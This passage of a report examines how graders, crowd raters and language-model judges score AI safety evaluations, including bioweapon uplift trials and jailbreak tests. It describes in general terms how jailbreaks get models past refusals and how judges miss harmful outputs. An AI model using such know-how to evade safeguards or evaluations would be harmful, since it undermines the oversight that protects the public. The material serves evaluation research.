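How to combine the two panels' figures depends on what the experts were judging. Under the guidelines, both panels were to judge the plan "in its entirety". If they did, both estimated the same quantity, and it is reasonable to average the estimates, which gives about 11 percent. If each panel considered only the obstacles in its own field, a successful plan would have to overcome both sets, so the figures should be multiplied, which gives about 0.5 percent. The same scores can therefore support a figure of 0.5, 2.6, 11 or 19.6 percent.

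Taking the lower figure guards against a false alarm from people who cannot judge the science, but it also biases the result downward, even when both panels are unbiased. Suppose the true figure were 5 percent and each panel's average had a random error of about 2 points. The lower of the two averages would typically be 3.9 percent, just under the cut-off. Adding a third panel could only lower the result or leave it unchanged.

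The cut-off is also fragile. Gupta and colleagues based it on a database of 89 past biological plots. None caused 100 or more casualties, the threshold they used for chemical weapons, so they counted the four that caused at least ten. Under the chemical threshold, the historical share would have been zero, and even the technical experts' 2.6 percent would have exceeded it. Even under the lower threshold, four plots in 89 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 2 to 11 percent.

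For mass casualties in the radiological plans, the technical and operational experts both averaged 21 percent, but some of this agreement is coincidence. For plans that participants wrote with the model from the start, the technical experts averaged 26 percent and the operational experts 20. For plans that participants revised with the model, the averages were 16 and 23. The panels disagreed about which kind of plan was more dangerous, and their differences canceled out when the two kinds were combined. Both panels' averages were far above the 2 percent cut-off for each kind of plan, so the verdict does not depend on the coincidence.

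The dispute over biology did not change the overall finding there, because no biological measure met the separate test for material uplift, which required a large enough rise for both new and revised plans. The radiological plans did meet that test, and Amazon changed the model's training and filters before release. Gupta and colleagues report that the model was below the thresholds in a follow-up test.

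Differences in graders' strictness affect a comparison between groups less than they affect a fixed cut-off. If a lenient panel adds five points to every plan, both groups' averages rise by five and the difference stays the same. Random disagreement, however, spreads the scores out and makes a real difference harder to detect. If the plans' scores have a reliability of 0.5, a study needs about twice as many plans to detect the same effect as it would with perfect grading. Poor agreement among graders therefore makes a study more likely to find no significant uplift, so readers need an agreement statistic as much for a reassuring result as for an alarming one.

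### How RAND and OpenAI handled disagreement in 2024

The research organization RAND had its experts discuss their disagreements. In its study, *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024), fifteen small teams spent up to seven weeks planning attacks. Some had only the internet, and the others also had one of two language models from the summer of 2023. Eight adjudicators graded the plans from 1 to 9, four on biology and four on security. Two worked at RAND, two at Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity consultancy, and two in biotechnology investment. The other two were a retired senior military officer and a member of a campus police department.

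A plan's overall score was the geometric mean of its biological and operational scores. This pulls the result toward the lower score, so a 2 and an 8 give 4 instead of 5. Like Amazon's rule, it reflects the idea that an attack needs both halves to work, but here neither half alone determines the overall score.

The adjudicators followed the Delphi method, in which experts score separately, hear each other's reasons and then score again. At a two-day meeting, the adjudicator who had scored a plan lowest gave their reasons first, then the one who had scored it highest, then the others. They then submitted their final scores.

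Mouton and colleagues describe the adjudicators as "initially in general agreement on most of the cases", with only modest changes after discussion, but they give no coefficient of agreement. Scores fell by an average of more than 0.50 points with formal adjudication, more than twice the statistically insignificant drop of 0.22 with access to a model. If the graders' discussion lowered scores equally in the groups with and without a model, the comparison between them is unaffected, but the report does not break the drop down by group. In any case, a study of this size could reliably detect only differences of about one point or more.

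The discussion may have changed the ranking of the plans. The highest score, 5.24, went to a team of experienced language model users who had started and finished late. Only four experts graded their plan, and they did so without the discussion. The runner-up scored 5.11 after discussion. If the late plan had lost the average half point in discussion, it would have come second. Mouton and colleagues warn about this difference in treatment. They also found that the team owed its success mainly to careful reading of the scientific literature.

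A Delphi meeting helps experts reach a considered judgment, because one who missed an error can learn of it from a colleague. But their agreement afterwards is poor evidence that a different panel would have reached the same judgment, since a persuasive or senior member can sway the others and make the final scores agree more closely than independent ones would. RAND collected scores before the meeting, and could have calculated alpha from those to find out whether another panel would have agreed.

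RAND's results also don't suggest that technical experts are always the stricter panel. The biologists gave the internet-only plans an average of 4.13, while the security experts gave them 3.06. Each panel judged only its own half of the plan, so this does not contradict the Amazon result. But an evaluator could not have used either study to predict which panel would be stricter in the other.

The study in OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) had more participants and fewer graders than RAND's. Fifty biologists with doctorates and fifty students each completed five research tasks. Half of the participants used only the internet, and the other half also had GPT-4. A virologist at Gryphon Scientific with more than ten years' experience in threat assessment scored the answers from 1 to 10 for accuracy, completeness and innovation. A second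 outside expert confirmed the scores, and a model then checked them. The experts did not know who had used GPT-4. OpenAI does not report a figure for how far the graders agreed or a procedure for settling differences.

Confirming a colleague's score is a weaker check than scoring independently. An expert who would have given a 5 may well accept a colleague's 6, so confirmation mostly catches large errors. Under the scoring rules, participants who missed a preliminary step also got no points for the more advanced steps in that category, so two experts who disagreed about one early step could end up several points apart.

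Access to GPT-4 raised average accuracy by 0.88 points for the biologists and 0.25 for the students. Neither increase was statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. The virologist's strictness would not affect these differences, because the same person graded participants with and without GPT-4. It could affect a second analysis, in which OpenAI counted how many participants reached 8 out of 10, a level it treated as cause for concern. A grader who was one point stricter would have turned every 8 into a 7. OpenAI repeated the analysis with a cut-off of 7 and got similar results.

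In this study, answers from people with model access tended to be longer and to include more relevant details. OpenAI acknowledges that the higher completeness scores might reflect how much people wrote down more than how much they knew. Length might also have weakened the blinding by letting graders guess which answers had come with a model's help. The bullet-point plans in the Amazon study raise a similar concern, although the instruction not to penalize brevity was meant to reduce it.

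### Verdicts that rest on very few graders

Later findings have rested on even less grading. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 describes a trial in which groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) calls groups of this size "extremely small". The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans with a detailed rubric, but Anthropic does not say how many people graded them or how far they agreed.

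The control group averaged 25 percent, and the group with Opus 4 averaged 63 percent. Anthropic expressed the uplift as a ratio, 2.53. It had decided that a ratio up to 2.8 would keep risk acceptable and that 5 or more would add significant risk. The ratio can change with the grader's strictness even when the gap between the groups stays at 38 points. If a stricter grader had taken four points off every plan, the averages would have been 21 and 59 percent and the ratio 2.81, just over the lower limit. If a more lenient grader had added five points to every plan, the ratio would have been 2.27. Grading was not the only source of uncertainty, since each average already had a margin of 13 points either way. Anthropic treated the result as too close to the limit to rule the danger out.

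In the same document, Anthropic describes another test, in which outside experts graded models' answers to 33 questions on biological weapons written by Deloitte staff. Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 each beat the human experts on 17 questions, compared with 18 for two earlier models. Anthropic warns that this test has "low scoring reliability due to human grading", which is a good reason not to read anything into a difference of one question. It gives no such warning about the acquisition trial, which people also graded by hand.

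A single expert did the grading in a trial of Beam, the AI company Reflection's first open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. According to Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), twenty people without a science background had five hours to write a laboratory protocol for a dangerous virus. Ten used Beam and ten used Kimi K3, a rival open-weight model. The expert marked each protocol pass or fail on 14 weighted indicators and gave extra credit for progressing through the stages in order.

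Seventeen of the twenty protocols scored zero. Kimi's group averaged 6.6 and Beam's 0.4, but one Kimi user's protocol scored 56. If the expert had given that protocol a zero, the Kimi group's average would have been about 1. The comparison between the models therefore depends mostly on one expert's score for one protocol. Reflection acknowledges this and concludes only that neither model offered material uplift to novices.

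A second grader would probably have supported that conclusion, since a protocol that fails every indicator is unlikely to get a much better score from anyone else. But high agreement would have been almost guaranteed. Two graders who agreed on the seventeen zeros and disagreed on the other three protocols would still match on 85 percent of them. The trial also had no group working without a model, so it could not measure uplift directly, though with scores so close to zero, any uplift could only have been small.

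Outside reviewers of the public evidence on Claude Mythos 5.1 estimated that Anthropic's human-graded tests for novel chemical and biological weapons might have relied on fewer than ten experts. Only three chemists gave feedback on the model's usefulness for chemical weapons, so they may have had a large part in Anthropic's decision that the model probably had not crossed the threshold. The reviewers agreed with that conclusion, but objected that the decision depended too heavily on a few subjective judgments and that Anthropic had disclosed no outside assessment of this risk.

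Panels this small can easily miss a minority opinion. If one in five qualified chemists would say that a model crosses the line, a panel of three has a 51 percent chance of including none of them. For a panel of ten, the chance is 11 percent.

The experts also come through a few firms. Gryphon Scientific supplied two of RAND's adjudicators as well as OpenAI's rubric and grader. Deloitte wrote Anthropic's knowledge questions, graded its acquisition trial and tested the models in conversation. Nemesys Insights worked on both Amazon exercises and built the rubric for Beam. It makes sense for developers to hire these firms because their knowledge is rare. But if one firm is wrong about what makes a weapons plan workable, the error could appear in several companies' results.

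### What developers disclose about graders

A reporting standard for this kind of evidence has existed since 2025. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, set out 28 criteria for how developers should report tests of chemical and biological capabilities, after consulting 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies. A report earns one point for each criterion it satisfies and half a point if it gives only the required minimum. Three of the criteria concern human graders:

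- **The people.** The minimum is their qualifications and any institutional affiliation. Full credit also requires their number and how the evaluators recruited them.
- **The process.** The minimum is a short description of the instructions and rubric, and whether grading was blind. Full credit also requires the number of independent graders per item and the way they settled disagreements.
- **The agreement.** The minimum is a statement of whether agreement was high. Full credit requires a suitable statistic, such as kappa or alpha, or an explanation of why none is suitable together with a description of the disagreements.

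Other criteria cover who wrote the rubric, how it was checked, and whether there were notable disagreements about what the results meant. McCaslin and colleagues wrote the standard for benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions. They caution that it is not sufficient for uplift studies, and some criteria may need adapting. The criteria about graders apply to both kinds of test with little change.

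| Study | Who graded | How differences were settled | Agreement reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mouton and colleagues | Eight experts | Discussion, then new scores | "General agreement", no figure |
| OpenAI | One expert; a second confirmed, and a model checked | Not described | None |
| Anthropic, acquisition trial | Deloitte, number not given | Not described | None |
| Gupta and colleagues | At least two technical and two operational experts per plan | An extra expert's score joined the average | None |
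| Reflection | One expert | Only one set of grades | None |

Under the STREAM standard, only RAND's remark would earn even half a point for reporting agreement. The RAND and OpenAI studies came out before STREAM, so they could not have followed it. Gupta and colleagues cite STREAM as evidence that companies' reports are hard to compare, but their own paper leaves out the agreement statistic.

STREAM's requirements could be stricter. A developer can earn full credit by reporting a single coefficient, without a confidence interval, the underlying counts, or whether the graders had already discussed their scores. In one of the standard's model answers, three graders score each question and discuss the 23 percent on which they differ. If they cannot reach consensus, they drop the question, which happens with 7 percent of responses. The procedure is transparent, but it removes the hardest cases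 from the final score. In a weapons evaluation, those may be the borderline outputs on which a breach finding depends.

### How much secrecy can excuse

Developers have good reasons to keep some of this material private. A rubric for a weapons task lists what a working answer must contain, and OpenAI withheld its rubric for that reason. Reflection reports that the designers of its rubric went further and left out several key indicators so that the document itself would not be dangerous. This made the grades less valid, because the expert could not give a protocol credit for including the missing indicators or withhold credit for omitting them. A protocol that lacked them might still have scored well.

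Secrecy is a much weaker reason for leaving out facts about the grading, because the number of graders, their degrees, the adjudication rate and the alpha contain no biology. But agreement figures for each step of a plan might reveal which steps experts consider the hardest, and in a small field a precise description of a grader's career could identify the person. Developers can deal with both risks by reporting only overall agreement and general qualifications, and McCaslin and colleagues explicitly allow them to leave out information that would identify individuals.

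Secrecy is a better reason to keep panels small. OpenAI limited its number of participants partly because each run of the test exposes more people to dangerous information. Grading could also expose people to such information, but an experienced virologist learns less from a novice's plan than a student would from completing the tasks.

The cost of expert grading is a practical obstacle. Gupta and colleagues describe their reliance on experts as a serious constraint and suggest that AI systems could give preliminary scores for people to validate. RAND's *Automated Grading for Efficiently Evaluating the Dual-Use Biological Capabilities* gives this idea some early support. Its model scored biology answers about as well as human experts did. But an expert who sees the model's score first may simply accept it, as a second expert may accept a colleague's. Evaluators would therefore need people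 to grade some plans without seeing the model's score.

Biosecurity experts independently graded the same plans in the Amazon study and, before their meeting, in RAND's. Three experts likewise scored each of the 120 answers in the Nova Premier exercise. Calculating an agreement coefficient from these scores would take little work and could be done without showing anyone new material, so neither effort nor secrecy explains why the figure is missing.

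McCaslin and colleagues propose that developers share details that really are sensitive with an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and publish a statement from it. Anthropic already shares its complete assessment of these risks with outside testing partners, including results it does not publish. But reading an assessment does not show whether other experts would have given the same grades. To find that out, a partner's own experts would have to grade a random sample of the plans before seeing the original scores. The developer could then publish how far the two panels agreed without releasing any plans.

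## Crowd workers and other non-expert raters

Non-experts are much easier to hire than virologists, and researchers who use them usually publish how much the raters agreed. The published figures range from nearly perfect agreement to little better than chance, even for similar tasks.

### What non-experts judge

The 17 annotators in Van Doren and Ford's red-teaming study rated each response on a five-point scale from "not at all harmful" to "extremely harmful". They were told to consider each response's real-world impact, and they marked responses in which the model simply declined to answer. Raters for *BabelSafe*, a multilingual safety benchmark, answer the narrower question of whether a text breaks a given safety rule.

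People can answer such questions consistently without knowing whether the content would work. Any reader can recognize a refusal or identify the topic. A numbered list of instructions for a crime looks harmful whether or not the steps are correct, so two raters who react to the list will agree. The topic affects ratings even when there is no answer to read. In *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people rated the harmfulness of 150 requests to an AI system from 0 to 100, without seeing any replies. Features of the requests, such as criminal activity or harm to children, explained 27 percent of the variation in the ratings.

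### One scale, eight models

Van Doren and Ford's overall alpha of about 0.80 conceals large differences between models. Ford, Van Doren and Dix (2026), in *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs*, put the same 726 prompts to the successors of the four original models and had 12 annotators rate the responses. They then reported agreement for each of the eight models. Five of them show the range (AC2 is a version of Gwet's AC1 for ordered scales):

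| Model | Ratings of "not at all harmful" | Exact agreement | Alpha | AC2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 81% | 79% | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Pixtral 12B | 38% | 46% | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81% | 71% | 0.36 | 0.96 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 89% | 64% | 0.28 | 0.96 |
| GPT-5 | 73% | 62% | 0.28 | 0.93 |

A shortage of harmful answers cannot be the whole explanation, because GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 have the same share of harmless ratings but very different alphas. Van Doren and Ford attributed the low agreement on Claude Sonnet 3.5 to its many refusals, but the follow-up's counts suggest otherwise. Annotators marked 63 percent of GPT-4o's ratings as outright refusals and only 13 percent of Claude Sonnet 3.5's, and the three models with the most outright refusals have the three highest alphas. Claude may also have declined in less formulaic ways that the annotators did not mark. Raters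 agreed most when they mostly had to recognize a refusal, and less when they had to judge how harmful an answer was.

Ford and colleagues note that most disagreements were one step apart, usually between "not at all" (1) and "mildly" (2) harmful. If they used the ordinal version of alpha, then when four in five ratings are 1s, as for Claude Sonnet 4.5, a split between 1 and 2 counts about 60 percent as much as a split between 1 and 5. Under AC2, the same split counts as minor.

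Disagreement over whether an output is "not at all harmful" or "mildly harmful" matters for the study's main result, because the attack success rate counts every rating above "not at all harmful". By that measure, harmful ratings rose from 19 percent for GPT-4o to 27 percent for GPT-5, and Ford and colleagues conclude that the newer model is more vulnerable. But more than half of GPT-5's harmful ratings were only "mildly harmful". If the count starts at "moderately harmful", the share falls from 15 percent for GPT-4o to 13 percent for GPT-5. The direction of the change therefore depends on whether "mildly harmful" ratings count, and annotators found those hardest to separate from "not at all harmful". A different panel also rated each generation of models.

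Human raters can also disagree more than models doing the same task. *StereoTales* (Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,580 associations between social groups and traits from stories written by 23 language models. The researchers asked those models and 247 people in the UK whether each association reinforced a harmful stereotype, with about eight people rating each one. The people disagreed with one another more than the models did, and gave the highest rating about three times as often. The models' closer agreement does not make them better raters, because some of it may come from a shared bias. Models from different companies tended to underrate the same stereotypes, including those about age, income and religion.

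### Why the figures vary so much

Agreement probably depends most on which items are rated. In *BabelSafe* (2026), individual raters matched the benchmark's own labels on 88.1 percent of simple queries but on 72.6 percent of responses that its designers had placed close to the line between safe and unsafe. *Paved with True Intents* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.55 for prompts chosen because a strong safety classifier had misjudged them. Its raters agreed most on prompts at the two ends of the scale. Low agreement on such items is weak evidence of how much the same raters would agree on ordinary conversations, where alpha can fall because harmful items are rare.

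Agreement also depends on the rating scale. The researchers calculated the kappa of 0.55 after reducing their four-step scale to yes or no, which removes disagreements between two degrees of harm but keeps those that cross the line between yes and no. On Ford and colleagues' five-step scale, annotators gave Pixtral 12B's responses the same rating less than half the time, although the alpha for those responses was more than twice the alpha for GPT-5's.

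Researchers also choose their raters in ways that affect agreement. *BabelSafe* admitted only people with high approval ratings on earlier work. Le Jeune and colleagues kept to one country because they expected a worldwide panel to give polarized ratings. Both choices are defensible, but they measure agreement within a selected group. Without a shared background or much training, agreement can be very low. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) covers 14 papers on general text labeling, not safety. In it, crowd workers reached an average alpha of 0.20 with the original human coders.

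### Who the raters are

Some disagreement is associated with raters' backgrounds. For *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) recruited 123 people in the United States, spread across age and ethnic groups, and had each rate the same 350 conversations in which someone had tried to provoke a chatbot. Most safety datasets have three to five ratings per item, too few to compare groups. After removing 19 people who had worked suspiciously fast or given every conversation the same label, Aroyo and colleagues still found a great deal of disagreement. Among the ethnic groups, Latine raters agreed with one another most when agreement was measured by a standard reliability coefficient, but white raters did when it was measured by the share who chose the most popular answer.

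A panel's makeup can change the verdict on an item. *Whose View of Safety?* (2025) simulated the small panels that developers often use, repeatedly drawing one panel of five raters from a single group and another five from everyone else to judge AI-generated images. Panels of South Asian, Latinx or Black raters flagged 24 to 28 items as biased that the other panels marked safe.

But demographic groups are a crude guide to individuals. In *PluriHarms*, people with more experience of online abuse gave higher harm ratings, while men, liberals and more educated people gave lower ones. Together, though, demographic and psychological traits explained only 2.3 percent of the variation, or 6.9 percent when Li and colleagues allowed the traits to interact. *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* (2026) cites earlier findings that raters' moral values and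 individual habits predict safety labels better than demographics do. Its own analysis, however, shows that culture matters even in datasets not designed to provoke cultural disagreement.

### When disagreement is information

Li and colleagues argue that developers should not treat such differences as noise and average them away. Their best evidence is that an individual's ratings are partly predictable. They gave GPT-4.1 a person's ratings of 100 requests and asked it to predict that person's ratings of the other 50. Its average error was about 20 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 25 when it worked from the group's average ratings. If the differences were pure noise, a person's own ratings would not have improved the predictions. Some of the improvement may come from a person's consistent habit of scoring everything high, which is not necessarily a difference in values.

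The argument is convincing for offensive content, because people's reactions are much of what the rating is supposed to measure. If a fifth of readers find a joke degrading, an average rating of "mildly harmful" hides their reaction. But whether a laboratory procedure works does not depend on anyone's reaction. If 80 of 100 raters believe that a step would succeed and it fails, those 80 are wrong, and publishing the full spread of votes does not correct their error.

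*Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) separates three sources of disagreement: mistakes in doing the task, ambiguous rules, and differences in values. All three can occur in weapons grading. Values matter most at the last step, when someone decides how much added risk counts as "significant". A virologist has no special authority on how much risk the public should accept, so a panel of ordinary people could reasonably help set the threshold, and their disagreement about it would deserve attention.

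Weapons graders also disagree because their experience differs, as with graders A and B in the invented example. To settle this, they need evidence about how often people like the user succeed, not a clearer rule or a discussion of values. Until they have that evidence, their disagreement is worth publishing as a sign that the success rate is uncertain. Disagreement among non-experts is much less informative because few of them have any experience on which to base an estimate.

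### Non-experts compared with experts

In the DICES data, the majority of the crowd and an in-house safety expert gave different verdicts on 34 percent of the conversations. The expert called the conversation unsafe and the crowd called it safe in 30 percent of all cases, and the reverse happened in 4 percent. The experts wrote the guidelines that raters follow, so the gap may reflect their knowledge of company policy more than their knowledge of what is dangerous. Majority voting could also have widened the gap, because a conversation that 40 percent of the crowd considered unsafe still counts as safe.

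The best comparison for technical material is a small RAND pilot, reported in *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026). Three research assistants with no more than introductory college biology graded 48 answers that a small language model, Mistral-7B, had written to specialist biology questions. The average grade from three biologists with doctorates served as the correct score. The assistants' scores were off by an average of 0.187 on a scale from 0 to 1. The best model judge was off by 0.120, but its advantage was no longer statistically significant after adjusting for differences between individual graders.

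The assistants did surprisingly well. In the same study, administrative assistants grading school essays had an average error of 0.159, so specialist biology seems to have been only slightly harder to grade. This is probably because the biologists had put much of their expertise into the rubric, which listed between 1 and 22 things that each answer should contain. The assistants gave a 0 or a 1 for each. Someone who has never worked in a laboratory can often find a listed item in a page of text, but is unlikely to notice a fatal mistake that the list does not cover, or to estimate whether an entire plan would succeed, as the experts in Gupta and colleagues' study had to do.

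The pilot also doesn't show how far a fourth biologist's scores would have fallen from the same average, which readers need to know because experts differ too. Dev and colleagues write in the main text that instructions discouraged web searches, but in an appendix they write that the assistants were neither encouraged to use the internet or AI tools nor discouraged from doing so. If any of the assistants consulted a chatbot, the scores are not purely those of non-experts.

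### Answers that look dangerous but do not work

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to answer a request it would normally refuse. Raters who count every compliant, harmful-looking answer as a success may greatly overstate the danger. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The Jailbreak Tax*. Because answers about weapons are hard to check, they trained models to refuse harmless questions with known answers, in subjects such as mathematics and biology, then applied eight jailbreaks and marked the answers. Every jailbreak got the models to answer mathematics questions, but accuracy fell by as much as 92 percent. A rater who looked only for compliance would have counted the wrong answers as successes. Accuracy fell to some extent on all five test sets, though the loss on weapons questions could be larger or smaller.

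Even with a detailed rubric, graders can overrate how dangerous an output is. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes an exercise in which outside testers tried to get past a model's safeguards. When the researchers read the high-scoring outputs, they found many that contained key words from the rubric but too little information for anyone to act on. These researchers had built the safeguards themselves, so an independent expert's opinion of those outputs would carry more weight. *How Real is Your Jailbreak?* (2026) proposes a separate category for answers that try to help but give false or unworkable instructions. The category is useful only if graders can recognize such answers, and on specialist material a non-expert usually needs a reliable reference answer to do so.

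Non-experts can also rate a dangerous output as safe. A short, dry technical reply may contain the one detail that an attacker lacks, and its tone would not alarm a crowd worker. Evaluators are less likely to discover this error, because they tend to recheck the answers that raters flagged rather than those that everybody passed. To estimate how often it happens, they could have experts grade a random sample of the outputs that non-experts unanimously called safe.

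## Language models as judges

Non-expert raters cost less than virologists, and a language model costs far less than either. Dev and colleagues estimate that grading with GPT-4.1 took less than a thousandth of the time and money that their non-expert graders needed. Evaluators who collect thousands of outputs therefore leave most of the grading to model judges. These judges have done at least as well as non-experts in some tests, but little better than chance in others. One widely used judge was right about 90 percent of the time in one study and about half the time in another.

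### From prompt to verdict

To turn an ordinary chat model into a judge, an evaluator writes a prompt that contains the original request, the tested model's answer, a rubric and instructions on how to reply. In the simplest version the judge replies with one word. Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, asked three small chat models whether an answer complied with a harmful request, and told them to reply only "Yes" or "No". A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word, so Gao could also calculate a score:

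p(harm) = p(Yes) / [p(Yes) + p(No)]

If the judge gives "Yes" a probability of 30 percent and "No" 20 percent, with the rest spread over other words, the score is 0.6. With a cut-off of 0.5, the answer counts as harmful.

Under StrongREJECT, a popular rubric for testing safeguards, the judge scores an answer from 0 to 1 based on whether the model refused and how specific and convincing the answer was. The rubric doesn't set a cut-off for counting an answer as a breach, so Davis, Emil-Popescu and Jana (2026), in *Did the LLM Answer the Question?*, chose 0.5. Their judges' scores averaged about 0.3 on answers that people had labeled as refusals. A refusal with that score would count as a breach if the cut-off were 0.25 but not if it were 0.5, so the number of breaches an evaluator finds depends partly on the cut-off they choose.

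A safety classifier is also a language model, but its developers have trained it further on answers that people had already labeled. The classifier for HarmBench, a public benchmark of harmful requests, compares the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" just as Gao's chat models did, but its standard of harm comes mostly from the training labels. An evaluator can change a chat model's standard by rewriting the rubric, while changing a classifier's standard takes new labels and more training. However, a chat model's verdicts can shift when its developer updates it.

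The choice of judge can largely determine an attack's reported success rate. Davis and colleagues had three chat models judge the results of one published attack on safeguards, using the same judging prompt. The reported success rate ranged from 6 percent to 88 percent. At most one of those two figures can be close to the truth, and a reader who saw only one couldn't tell whether it was accurate.

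### Precision and recall

Two numbers describe a judge's errors better than overall accuracy does. Precision is the share of a judge's flags that are right. Recall is the share of harmful outputs that it flags. Gao measured both on 596 HarmBench answers that three people had each labeled, taking the majority label as correct. The published figures imply that people called about 270 of the answers harmful. They also give the share of answers that each judge flagged, which is what an evaluator would have reported as the attack success rate:

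| Judge | Precision | Recall | Answers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 0.835 | 0.974 | 53% |
| Phi-3.5-mini (chat model) | 0.810 | 0.648 | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B (chat model) | 0.940 | 0.174 | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B (chat model) | 0.889 | 0.059 | 3% |
| Majority of three people | | | 45% |

The smallest chat model missed about 254 of the 270 harmful answers. Its precision of 0.889 would look respectable if a report left out recall, but its accuracy was 57 percent, barely above the 55 percent a judge would get by answering "No" every time. A developer who used this model as a judge could report in good faith that only 3 percent of attacks had worked.

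Gao recommends multiplying the reported rate by the judge's precision. This works well for the classifier, lowering its figure from 53 percent to 44. It makes the chat models' figures less accurate, because those models mainly err by missing harmful answers and the correction only removes false flags. Dividing by recall as well would fix the figures for this sample. But recall varied widely between judges and could vary as much between samples, so a correction calculated on one set of answers may be badly wrong for the next.

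Precision doesn't carry over between samples either, because it depends on how common harmful answers are. The classifier flagged about 16 percent of the harmless answers, but its precision was still 84 percent because nearly half the answers in the sample were harmful. If only 20 outputs in 1,000 were dangerous, the same error rates would cut its precision to 11 percent.

The comparison between the two kinds of judge is somewhat unfair to the chat models, which were very small and whose prompts Gao did not tune. HarmBench's developers also made this set of answers to validate their own classifier. The chat models' recall is a good reason to test a judge before using it, but it is weak evidence about chat models in general. Gao also found that the wording around harmful content can change a judge's verdict even when the content stays the same.

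### Outputs that one judge has already flagged

The bleakest results come from Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026), in *A Coin Flip for Safety*. They put 100 HarmBench requests to four open-weight models, using five attack methods, and compared human labels with the verdicts of four model judges: Aegis-Guard, the HarmBench classifier, JailJudge and Llama Guard 3. The researchers labeled 2,370 answers themselves and hired people to label another 4,272, which makes 6,642. (The paper gives the total once as 6,442, but the parts add up to the larger number.)

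Half the answers in the main test were harmful, so guessing would score 50 percent. The paper gives two figures for the judges' average accuracy, 53 and 57 percent. Moving the cut-off between harmful and harmless would not have helped much. On answers from one of the tested models, JailJudge scored a harmful answer higher than a harmless one 48 to 64 percent of the time, depending on the attack, compared with 50 percent for random scoring.

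The way Schwinn and colleagues chose the outputs helps explain such low accuracy. A fifth model judge, trained on the StrongREJECT rubric, first graded every output, and people labeled only the ones it flagged. This screened out plain refusals, which judges get right most easily. The researchers did it because most attacks fail, and paying people to read thousands of refusals would have used up the budget. Errors in the human labels cannot explain the low accuracy, because the researchers checked 90 of the hired labelers' verdicts and agreed with 95 percent of them.

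Suppose one judge flags 1,000 of 10,000 outputs, and a second judge is right on 55 percent of those and 99 percent of the rest. The second judge's overall accuracy is about 95 percent, but it would look close to useless in a study of only the flagged outputs. Filtering by one judge's score also makes similar judges look worse at telling outputs apart, much as an entrance exam predicts grades poorly among students who all passed it.

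The study shows that once one model judge has flagged an output under attack conditions, another judge of the same kind adds very little information. This is a serious problem for a breach finding, which usually rests on flagged outputs. The study does not show that half of all judges' verdicts are wrong. It also cannot show how many harmful outputs the first judge missed, because nobody labeled the ones it passed.

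The most damaging finding is that nearly four in five of the first judge's flags were false alarms, once a reporting error is corrected. People labeled 1,437 of the 6,642 answers harmful (22 percent) and 5,205 harmless (78 percent), but Schwinn and colleagues print the two percentages the wrong way round.

The share of answers that would actually have helped an attacker was probably below 22 percent, because the labels recorded only whether the model complied. Labelers could mark an answer harmful if it tried to help, even if its instructions would fail in practice or its code would not run. The same rule could make a careful judge look inaccurate, since the study counted it as an error if the judge passed an answer because its content was worthless. The study therefore tests whether judges can tell that a model complied, which is the first of the five questions in a grade, but not whether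 they can recognize instructions that work.

False alarms also add up when an attack makes many attempts. One of the five attacks tried each request up to 10,000 times, and evaluators normally count a request as broken if the judge flags any of the attempts. A judge that wrongly flags one harmless answer in 1,000 would almost certainly flag at least one of 10,000 harmless answers. In one comparison, the attack that looked most successful had the lowest success rate after Schwinn and colleagues corrected for the judge's precision. They advise evaluators to collect several flagged answers for each request before calling it broken. At a precision of 22 percent, ten flagged answers would include at least one truly harmful answer about 92 percent of the time, if the judge's mistakes were independent. Often they won't be, because a judge that wrongly flags one answer to a request may wrongly flag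 the next nine for the same reason. Having a person read the flagged answers would be more reliable.

### Judges that are wrong together

Some developers use several model judges and take a majority vote or an average. Schwinn and colleagues tested whether agreement among their four judges was a sign of accuracy. They gave each answer a concordance score, which is 1 when the four are unanimous, about 0.19 when one dissents and 0 when they split evenly. For several requests, the judges were almost unanimous but consistently disagreed with the human labels. The average of the judges' scores did not clearly match the human ratings either.

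In a second test, the researchers scored one judge at a time on only the answers that the other three had all misjudged. Three of the judges, whose overall accuracy was 51, 54 and 59 percent, scored between 17 and 30 percent on those answers, so a judge was more likely to be wrong when the others were wrong too.

This may happen because the judges all flag too much, rather than because they misread the same details. Suppose four judges each flag 90 percent of answers, independently and at random. On a balanced sample, each would be right half the time. But nearly all the answers that three of them got wrong would be harmless ones they had flagged, and the fourth would be right on only about 10 percent of those. Raising the cut-off could correct a shared tendency to flag too much, but not a shared misunderstanding. JailJudge's poor results at every cut-off suggest that misunderstanding played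 a part. In either case, a unanimous verdict from model judges is much weaker evidence than one from the same number of independent graders.

Schwinn and colleagues also propose a more dependable benchmark, made up of the 41 requests whose answers the judges graded most accurately. The judges' average accuracy on these is 70 percent, but some of the gain over the full set comes from choosing the requests after seeing the results. A larger problem is that a model could be safe on these requests and dangerous on those the benchmark leaves out.

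A judge may also rate answers from its own model family too leniently, a bias that Dev and colleagues list among the known faults of model judges. In the study by Vishnubhotla and colleagues, GPT-4o mini wrote all the answers and was also one of the six judges. It gave the same safety verdict, evidently "safe", to all 300 of its answers to questions about regulated matters, in all six languages. Two judges from other companies were almost as uniform, so the answers may have seemed harmless even without this bias. But an evaluator who had used only GPT-4o mini could not have ruled the bias out.

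### Violence and regulated advice

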